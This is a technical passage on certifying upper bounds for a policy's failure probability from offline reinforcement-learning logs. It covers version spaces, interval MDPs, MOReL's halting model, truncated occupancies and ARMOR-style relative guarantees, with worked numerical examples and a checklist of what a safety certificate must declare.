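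Liu and colleagues prove that, with ordinary offline data and coverage, no method can learn from polynomially many records under this condition. A log from one behaviour policy π_b measures average errors only in the direction X(π_b), and the condition doesn't connect errors at individual state-action pairs. Liu and colleagues restore the guarantee by requiring policy feature coverage instead of coverage of state-action pairs, and by using double policy sampling, which draws a policy at random before collecting each record. A hospital log from a single protocol doesn't meet this sampling requirement. If either change is missing, learning from polynomially many records is again impossible.

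### What held-out data can and can't test

Data can test some models without any assumption about structure. Jiang and Xie point out that any image classifier's error rate on held-out examples is close to its true error rate. With 10,000 examples, the two differ by at most 0.014 with 95% confidence. Policies can be tested similarly by reweighting held-out episodes, but over 20 steps the episode weights stay small only if the tested policy's action probabilities are never more than about 1.05 times those of the policy that collected the data.

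The natural test of a transition model is the average log-probability it assigns to held-out transitions. On average, this score equals minus the entropy of the true next-state distribution, minus the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the truth and the model. The entropy is the same for every model, so the score correctly ranks two models under the data distribution. But the entropy is unknown, so the score doesn't show how far even the better model is from the truth.

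Suppose a learned model pools the middle states in the hidden-subset system and predicts X, Y and Z with probabilities 1/8, 1/2 and 3/8 from each. Held-out frequencies match these predictions. The model's average loss is 0.97 nats per transition, and a verifier cannot know that the true model's average loss is 0.56 in world 1 or 0.69 in world 2. In world 1, the pooled model has a total variation error of 3/8 at every middle state. The maximum-likelihood bound rules out such an error only if the true model belongs to a small class, which is one of the assumptions the verifier wanted to test.

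Even when the relevant groups are visible, a test can miss an error that matters elsewhere. Suppose the 100 transitions with feature (0,1) in the running example come from two kinds of pair, 50 of each, which the feature map wrongly treats as alike. One kind fails with probability 0.05 and the other with probability 0.15, so the model predicts about 0.10 for both. The observed difference has a standard error of 0.06, so the usual 5% test misses the true difference more often than not.

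This mistake gives the model a root-mean-square error of 0.016 under the data distribution. Under a target policy that visits only the second kind, the error is 0.05, about three times as large. The policy's density ratio of 20 would allow an increase by a factor of up to 4.5. Over 10 steps, the model predicts a failure probability of 0.65, but the true probability is 0.80.

Completeness determines how often this multiplication happens. The bound of Liu and colleagues assumes completeness and multiplies the squared error under the data by the coverage coefficient once, apart from factors of H, while the bound of Wang and colleagues does without completeness and multiplies by a coefficient at every step. If each coefficient is 2 and there are 10 steps, the first bound multiplies the squared error by 2 and the second by 1,024. The verifier can't determine from a held-out sample which case applies,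 because completeness is a condition on every pair, including pairs missing from the log.

A test can't check pairs that have no records, so held-out data can't separate feature maps A and B either. If the log also contains another action that both maps place at (0.5, 0.5), the verifier can check whether that action's failure rate is the average of p_1 and p_2. A match would support the feature assigned to that action, but the feature of the untried action would remain an assumption.

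## What a verifier can certify about a given policy

A verifier can't use held-out data to check a model at state-action pairs without records, so a bound on a policy that visits such pairs rests partly on assumptions. How strong these assumptions must be depends on which pairs the target policy visits. The policy may stay among well-recorded pairs, take unrecorded actions whose features are known, leave the data in some episodes, or have no connection to the data.

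### Failure as a value

With a reward of 1 for entering an unsafe state, as in the first section, a policy's value is its probability of failing within H steps. Let F_M(π) be this value for policy π under transition model M. The verifier's bound is the largest such probability in the version space:

F⁺(π) = max over M in the version space of F_M(π).

The reward here marks harm, so the worst case is the maximum, whereas pessimistic methods take a minimum. Like CPPO's lower bound, F⁺(π) is valid at the version space's confidence level, however poorly the data cover the policy. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026), an introduction to the subject, calls this worst-case calculation the policy evaluation problem.

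The calculation also works for events other than failure. If the reward is 1 for the first visit to any state-action pair that has no records, the maximum is an upper bound on the probability that the policy ever visits such a pair.

### A policy that stays among recorded pairs

If a system has a modest number of states, the verifier can use an interval Markov decision process, which gives a range for each transition probability instead of a single number.

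1. For each recorded pair and each possible next state, compute a confidence interval for the transition probability from the counts.
2. Divide the permitted error among the intervals, so that they all hold at once with 95% confidence.
3. Work backwards from the last step. In each state, choose the probabilities within the intervals that make failure most likely under the policy's action.

Suppose the probability of moving to an unsafe state is between 0.01 and 0.05, to a risky state between 0.1 and 0.3, and to a safe state between 0.6 and 0.9. The policy later fails with probability 0.4 from the risky state and 0.1 from the safe one. The worst case assigns probability 0.05 to the unsafe state, 0.3 to the risky state and the remaining 0.65 to the safe state. The worst-case failure probability is 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.65 × 0.1 = 0.235.

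Robust value iteration does this calculation while also optimising the policy. *Temporal Logic Control of Nonlinear Stochastic Systems with Online Performance Optimization* (2026) describes it as efficient and notes that the model checkers PRISM and Storm implement it. If the intervals contain the true probabilities, a policy's worst-case value is a lower bound on its performance, as *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs* (2026) explains.

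This claim needs no features or small class of candidate models, but the recorded state must include everything that affects the next transition, and the records must come from the system in which the policy will run. With 1,000 states, four actions and 10 possible next states for each state-action pair, there are 40,000 intervals. Dividing the allowed error probability among them makes each margin only about twice as wide as it would be for a single interval.

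In a large state space, separate intervals are useless, so the verifier needs a realizable class of models and uses the version space instead of the intervals. If the policy's density ratio is small, F⁺(π) approaches the true failure probability as the amount of data grows.

Safety is harder to certify without a time limit, even where records are plentiful. If 10,000 records of a state-action pair all lead to safe states, the failure probability at that pair could still be as high as 0.0003 at 95% confidence. If the policy uses the pair at every step, this adds at most 0.003 to the probability of failure over 10 steps, but with no time limit, any positive failure probability at the pair makes eventual failure certain.

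*Certifying Almost-Sure Reachability in Unknown MDPs* (2026) studies claims such as "the policy reaches its goal with probability one" for a fixed policy in a finite system. The usual proof is a ranking supermartingale, a function of the state that must fall on average at every step until the policy reaches the goal. Whether it falls depends on the transition probabilities, so a proof that is correct for the learned model may be wrong for the true one. Without further information about the system, nobody can learn such a proof from samples, or check a proposed one, with a probabilistic guarantee.

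Knowing which transitions are possible can help a verifier. *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* (Bahmani, Paul and colleagues, 2026) treats the case where every interval is either exactly zero or has a positive lower limit, so that verifying long-run requirements reduces to analysing an ordinary MDP. Where an interval includes both zero and positive values, the worst case can add or remove a transition. If the set of possible transitions is known, *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs* allows the verifier to replace a lower limit of zero with a small positive number. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which uses worst-case probabilities to compute a safety filter for a learned policy, gives transitions that don't exist a probability of exactly zero. A verifier needs independent grounds for such a zero,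 because a transition's absence from the log doesn't prove that it's impossible.

### A policy covered through known features

In the running example, the target policy always takes an action that the behaviour policy never took. Suppose that 9 of the 900 transitions with feature (1,0) ended in an unsafe state, as before, but only 5 of the 100 with feature (0,1) did. The observed unsafe shares are 0.01 and 0.05.

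Hoeffding's inequality gives an upper limit of p̂ + √(ln 40 / (2n)) on each true probability with 97.5% confidence, where p̂ is the observed share in n independent records. The limits are 0.055 for p_1 and 0.186 for p_2, and both hold at once with 95% confidence. Their implications for the untried action depend on the assumptions.

| Assumption about the untried action | Limit per step | Limit per step with exact binomial intervals | Limit within 10 steps, from the second column |
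|---|---|---|---|
| Its feature is (0.5, 0.5) | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.72 |
| It mixes μ_1 and μ_2 in unknown proportions | 0.19 | 0.11 | 0.87 |
| It may lead to a third, unseen distribution | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Its feature is (0.5, 0.5), but the 100 transitions are missing | 0.53 | 0.51 | above 0.99 |

In the first row, the limit is the average of 0.055 and 0.186. In the second row, the worst mixture consists entirely of μ_2, so the limit is 0.186. In the third row, all the next states from the unseen distribution could be unsafe. In the last row, p_2 could be 1, so the limit is half of 1.055. More transitions with feature (1,0) can't bring this limit below one half.

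All four rows describe the same untried action, so the increase from 0.12 to 1 comes only from the verifier's assumptions. We can't tell from the log which assumption is right. Certifying this policy therefore requires an argument from outside the log to justify the feature, for example that the untried treatment is an equal blend of two recorded ones that don't interact.

The exact binomial (Clopper–Pearson) interval, one of the standard choices listed in *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs*, nearly halves the first limit. Both types of limit assume that the decision to stop recording didn't depend on the outcomes. If a hospital stops using an action after its first accident, the number of accidents in the log for that action doesn't follow a binomial distribution.

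Some systems link recorded and unrecorded pairs in a similar way without a feature map. Suppose the state of a factored system has five components with 10 values each, and each component's next value depends only on its own current value and the action. There are 100,000 states, but the verifier has to estimate only 50 distributions for each action. It can estimate the transitions from a state that never occurs in the data, under a given action, if each of the state's component values occurs there with that action.

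*Efficient Solution and Learning of Robust Factored MDPs* (2025) builds a set of factored models that contains the true one with a chosen confidence, and computes a policy that does well in the worst of them. With that confidence, the policy's true value in every state is no worse than its computed value. According to the paper, some earlier methods for these models couldn't guarantee a valid lower bound, even with correct confidence sets. The factored structure is again an assumption, because two components may interact only in combinations missing from the log.

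### A policy that sometimes leaves the data

Many policies mostly repeat recorded behaviour and occasionally do something new. A simple rule is to treat every departure from the data as the worst possible outcome. *MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020) builds this rule into learned models.

A state-action pair is known if the learner can guarantee that the total variation distance between P̂ and P there is at most α. Every other pair is unknown, even if the model is accurate there. The pessimistic model uses P̂ at known pairs. Unknown pairs always lead to an extra state called HALT, which has no exit and gives the lowest possible reward, −R_max, at every step.

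Let J(π) be the true value of a policy and J_p(π) its value in the pessimistic model. Kidambi and colleagues prove that, for every policy,

J_p(π) ≤ J(π) + (2R_max/(1 − γ)) · (e_0 + γα/(1 − γ)), and

J_p(π) ≥ J(π) − (2R_max/(1 − γ)) · (e_0 + γα/(1 − γ) + E[γ^T]).

Here e_0 is the total variation distance between the true and learned starting distributions, and T is the first time the policy visits an unknown pair in the true system. If it never does, T is infinite and the last term vanishes. The factor 2R_max/(1 − γ) is the full range of possible values, so the terms in brackets are errors as a share of that range. The first inequality makes the pessimistic value an approximate lower bound on the true value of any policy. Coverage matters only in the second, which limits how far the pessimistic value can fall below the true value.

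For a failure probability over H steps, let HALT count as a failure. Let F̂ be the probability of failing or halting in the pessimistic model, F the true failure probability, and q the probability that the policy reaches an unknown pair in the true system. If the starting distribution is known, the argument behind the simulation lemma gives

F ≤ F̂ + Hα and F̂ ≤ F + q + Hα.

Errors at unknown pairs don't appear, because both calculations stop there.

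In the running example, suppose the policy takes an action with feature (1,0) at 99% of steps and an action that nothing connects to the data at the other 1%. Using the limit of 0.055 for p_1, the chance of failing or halting is at most 0.99 × 0.055 + 0.01 = 0.065 at each step, and at most 0.49 over 10 steps. For a policy that always takes the recorded action, the 10-step limit is 0.43. The first policy leaves the data in nearly 10% of episodes, but its limit is only about 0.05 higher because the 0.43 limit already includes failures in many of those episodes.

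A verifier must assign the state after an unknown state-action pair the worst value under the reward in use. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also ends the episode at pairs that its detector marks as unreliable, but gives a reward of zero from then on. If a verifier did the same with a reward of 1 for failure, it would count every departure from the data as safe.

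The share of discounted time a policy spends on unknown pairs can be misleading, because it doesn't show how often the policy enters them. With γ = 0.99, a policy with a share of 0.1% may enter unknown pairs in about 10% of episodes, for one step each, or in 0.1% of episodes and stay there from the start. The term E[γ^T] distinguishes these cases, and is at most the share of time divided by 1 − γ. Kidambi and colleagues also prove a lower bound for any method that learns a policy from the data. In the system they use to prove it, the unavoidable loss is proportional to the best policy's share of time on unrecorded pairs and to 1/(1 − γ)², as in their upper bound. The two bounds differ by a factor of 8 ln(1/(1 − γ)), or about 37 at γ = 0.99.

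### Deciding which pairs are known

The weak point of the halting construction is that it needs a guarantee of accuracy at each known pair. Maximum likelihood doesn't provide one, because it limits only the average error. Counts can provide one in a small system, but this takes a lot of data. With 10 possible next states, the standard Weissman inequality requires about 50,000 records of a single pair to bring the total variation error below 0.01 with 95% confidence. Even with that accuracy, the term Hα would add 0.1 to the bound over 10 steps.

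In their experiments, Kidambi and colleagues use a different detector. They train four neural networks on the same data, with different starting weights and data orders, and mark a pair as unknown if any two networks' predictions for it are further apart than a threshold. The user has to tune this threshold, and it doesn't correspond to any α.

Agreement among the networks doesn't prove that they are right. If all four generalised according to feature map A in the running example, they would agree on the untried action even if map B were correct, and the detector would mark the action as known.

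Kidambi and colleagues tested the method on four simulated walking and running tasks. During training, the policy's value in the pessimistic model never substantially exceeded its value in the simulator. This is good evidence that the construction stops a learner from exploiting errors in the model. It doesn't give a confidence level for another system, where the networks may all make similar wrong predictions.

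### Counting only the covered visits

Huang, Chen and Jiang (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning in Low-Rank MDPs with Density Features*, estimate how often the policy visits each state, counting only the visits that the data support, rather than give guarantees at individual state-action pairs. In their setting, the next-state factor μ is known and the feature map φ is not, which is the reverse of a linear MDP.

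The verifier chooses two thresholds, C_x for states and C_a for actions, which may vary by step. Let ρ_h be the distribution of states in the data at step h, and let π_b be the behaviour policy. The truncated occupancy starts from the true starting distribution. Three operations then produce the truncated occupancy at each step from the one before.

1. In each state, reduce the policy's probability for an action to C_a · π_b(a|s) if it is higher.
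2. Reduce the occupancy of each state to C_x · ρ_h(s) if it is higher.
3. Apply the true transition probabilities to what remains.

The probability removed in the first two operations never returns, so the truncated occupancies add up to at most 1. Huang and colleagues prove that the truncated occupancy of a state never exceeds the true one, and that the two are equal if the ratios never exceed the thresholds. The probability missing at one step is at most the amount missing at the previous step plus what the thresholds remove in between.

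Suppose the data distribution over two states is 0.98 and 0.02, and the policy visits them with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3. With C_x = 5, the second state's occupancy falls from 0.3 to 0.1, so 0.2 of the probability is missing. With C_x = 15, none is missing, but the learner needs about nine times as many episodes for the same accuracy.

Their algorithm estimates the truncated occupancy one step at a time. It fits the data's state distributions by maximum likelihood, using the known μ. It then uses regression to predict the ratio of the policy's occupancy to the data distribution at the next step, and multiplies this ratio by the fitted distribution. It predicts ratios because regressing directly on the occupancies gives the wrong answer even with unlimited data.

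With probability at least 1 − δ, the sum over states of the absolute errors is at most ε at every step, if the number of episodes is of order

d · H · (Σ_h C_x C_a)² · log(1/δ) / ε².

The data need not cover the policy at all. For d = 2, H = 10, both thresholds equal to 2, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.05, the formula gives about 40 million episodes, ignoring constants and further logarithms. The theorem also requires the behaviour policy's action probabilities to be known.

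Since truncation loses visits, the sum over unsafe states gives a lower bound on the probability of failure, which is the wrong direction for a certificate. The verifier should instead add up the truncated occupancy of the safe states at the end of the episode, with unsafe states made permanent. The policy survives with at least this probability, apart from the estimation error. So

F ≤ 1 − (estimated truncated occupancy of safe final states) + ε,

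and all the missing probability counts as failure, just as it does in the halting model. The difference is that truncation keeps the part of a poorly covered state's visits that the data can support, where MOReL discards all of them.

For the untried action in the running example, truncation gives a limit of 1. The behaviour policy never took the action, so the first operation reduces its probability to zero, whatever C_a is. The version-space calculation gives a limit of 0.19 if the action can only mix μ_1 and μ_2. The truncated occupancy is useful for policies that overuse rare actions and states, but it can't extend a claim to actions and states that are absent from the data.

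### What the data show about coverage

Most coverage coefficients other than the action ratio depend on the true occupancy or the true feature map, so a verifier can't compute them. Uehara and Sun define their model-based coefficient through each candidate model's distance from the true model, so computing it requires knowing the true model.

Jiang and Xie note that when the features are known and have length at most 1, every policy's relative condition number is at most 1/σ, where σ is the smallest eigenvalue of the data's second-moment matrix. A verifier can use this simple bound in place of the number itself. In the running example, σ is 0.1, so the bound is 10, while the target policy's relative condition number is 2.78. With one-hot features, σ is the smallest probability of any pair in the data, so a single rare pair makes the bound useless even if the policy never visits that pair.

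The verifier can compute a tighter substitute from the version space. For each remaining model, it computes the policy's occupancy and the coefficient that would apply if that model were true, using that model's feature map. The version space contains the true model at the stated confidence, so the largest of these coefficients is an upper bound on the true one, apart from sampling error in the second moments. If feature maps A and B both remain, the possible relative condition numbers are 2.78 and 10, so the verifier reports 10. The action ratio is still infinite under both.

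The two constructions for policies that leave the data also measure coverage. In the halting model, the probability q̂ of reaching HALT differs from the true probability q by at most Hα, because the chance of a first departure depends only on transitions at known pairs. The verifier can therefore estimate how often the policy leaves the data without knowing what happens outside it. For the truncated occupancy, the amount missing at each step is 1 minus its total, which is known to within ε.

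F⁺(π) is valid without these numbers, but they help explain why it is high. More records of the same kind will lower it if the policy's departures account for little of it, but not if they account for most of it. In the running example, about three quarters of the 0.12 limit comes from the 100 transitions with feature (0,1), so new records in that direction would lower the limit much more than new records in the other.

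### A policy the data do not cover

When nothing connects a policy to the data, the upper bound on its failure probability is 1, as the argument with P_0 and P_1 showed. Interval methods give the same bound automatically. *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs* assigns the interval from 0 to 1 to every next state of a state-action pair without records. In the worst case, that pair leads straight to an unsafe state, so it behaves like a transition to MOReL's HALT state.

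A comparison with another policy may still be possible. Bhardwaj, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Model for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, present a method called ARMOR that starts from a reference policy, such as the driving rule or diagnostic procedure now in use. ARMOR keeps a version space of models that fit the data nearly as well as the best one, and outputs the policy

π̂ = argmax over π of min over M in the version space of [J_M(π) − J_M(π_ref)],

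where J_M(π) is the value of π in model M. The reference policy is one of the candidates, and its difference from itself is zero in every model. The best worst-case difference is therefore at least zero. If the version space contains the true model, π̂ is at least as good as the reference policy in the true system, whatever the data cover. Earlier guarantees of this kind applied only to the behaviour policy, but here the reference policy may take actions that the log doesn't contain.

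In an example by Bhardwaj and colleagues, an agent starts in the middle of five cells in a row. The leftmost cell gives a reward of 0.1 and the rightmost gives 1. The data contain only moves to the left, and the reference policy always moves right. An ordinary pessimistic learner would go left, the only direction the data cover. ARMOR's version space includes models where the right side is very good, and in those models any policy that goes left earns much less reward than the reference. ARMOR therefore copies the reference policy and goes right.

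The relative guarantee holds for every threshold large enough to keep the true model in the version space. A claim against any other policy needs more. The shortfall against a comparison policy π† is at most of order

(√C(π†) + √C(π_ref)) · (V_max/(1 − γ)) · √(log(|𝓜|/δ)/n),

where V_max is the largest possible value and C is essentially Uehara and Sun's model-based coefficient, extended to cover errors in the reward. Both the comparison policy and the reference policy must now be covered, and the threshold must not be too large. The practical version of ARMOR replaces the version space with a penalty and trains a neural network as the adversary, so the proof doesn't apply to it exactly.

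A verifier can apply the same idea to a finished policy without optimising the policy. The largest value of F_M(π) − F_M(π_ref) over the version space is an upper bound on how much more often π fails than π_ref. Each comparison must use the same model for both policies so that any uncertainty they share cancels.

Suppose both policies begin with the same unrecorded action, which fails with unknown probability u. The target policy then takes one action with feature (1,0), and the reference policy takes one with feature (0,1). The upper bound on each policy's failure probability is 1, because u could be 1. The difference between their failure probabilities is (1 − u)(p_1 − p_2), which is at most 0.055 by the Hoeffding limit on p_1. With exact binomial limits, p_1 is at most 0.019 and p_2 is at least 0.016, so the difference is at most 0.003. Taking the worst case for each policy separately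 would give a bound of 1 on the difference.

As with the pessimistic guarantees, the verifier can add the reference policy's failure rate to the relative bound to get an absolute one. If the reference policy's operating record in the same system shows a failure rate of at most 0.04, the target policy's is at most 0.095. The error probabilities of the two bounds add, so if each holds with 95% confidence, the absolute bound holds with 90% confidence.

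### What a certificate must declare

A number such as "at most 0.12" means little unless the certificate also declares the following.

- **The event and the horizon.** Which states count as unsafe, and within how many steps. A claim with no time limit also needs independent knowledge of which transitions are possible.
- **The system.** Where and when someone collected the data, and how far the deployed system may differ from the logged one.
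- **The records.** How many there are, whether they are independent, and whether earlier outcomes influenced which records exist.
- **The model class.** Which models the verifier allowed, and what ties pairs without records to pairs with them. If this is a feature map, the certificate should give the reason for believing it where there are no data.
- **The treatment of departures.** How often the policy may leave the data, and whether the bound counts these episodes as failures. If a detector decides which pairs are known, the certificate should say whether its guarantee is a proof or a tuned threshold.
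- **The confidence level.** Whether it applies to one policy chosen before anyone saw the data, or to all policies at once.
- **The calculation.** Whether the search for the worst model was exact, or at least erred on the side of too high a failure probability.
- **The reference policy, for a relative claim.** Which policy it is, and what evidence there is of its own safety.

For the running example, a full certificate would read: "In the system that produced the log, the policy enters an unsafe state within 10 steps with probability at most 0.72. This holds with 95% confidence if the 1,000 records are independent and the untried action has feature (0.5, 0.5) in every state. If the untried action mixes the two recorded outcome distributions in unknown proportions, the limit rises to 0.87. If it can have any other outcome, the log gives no limit below 1."
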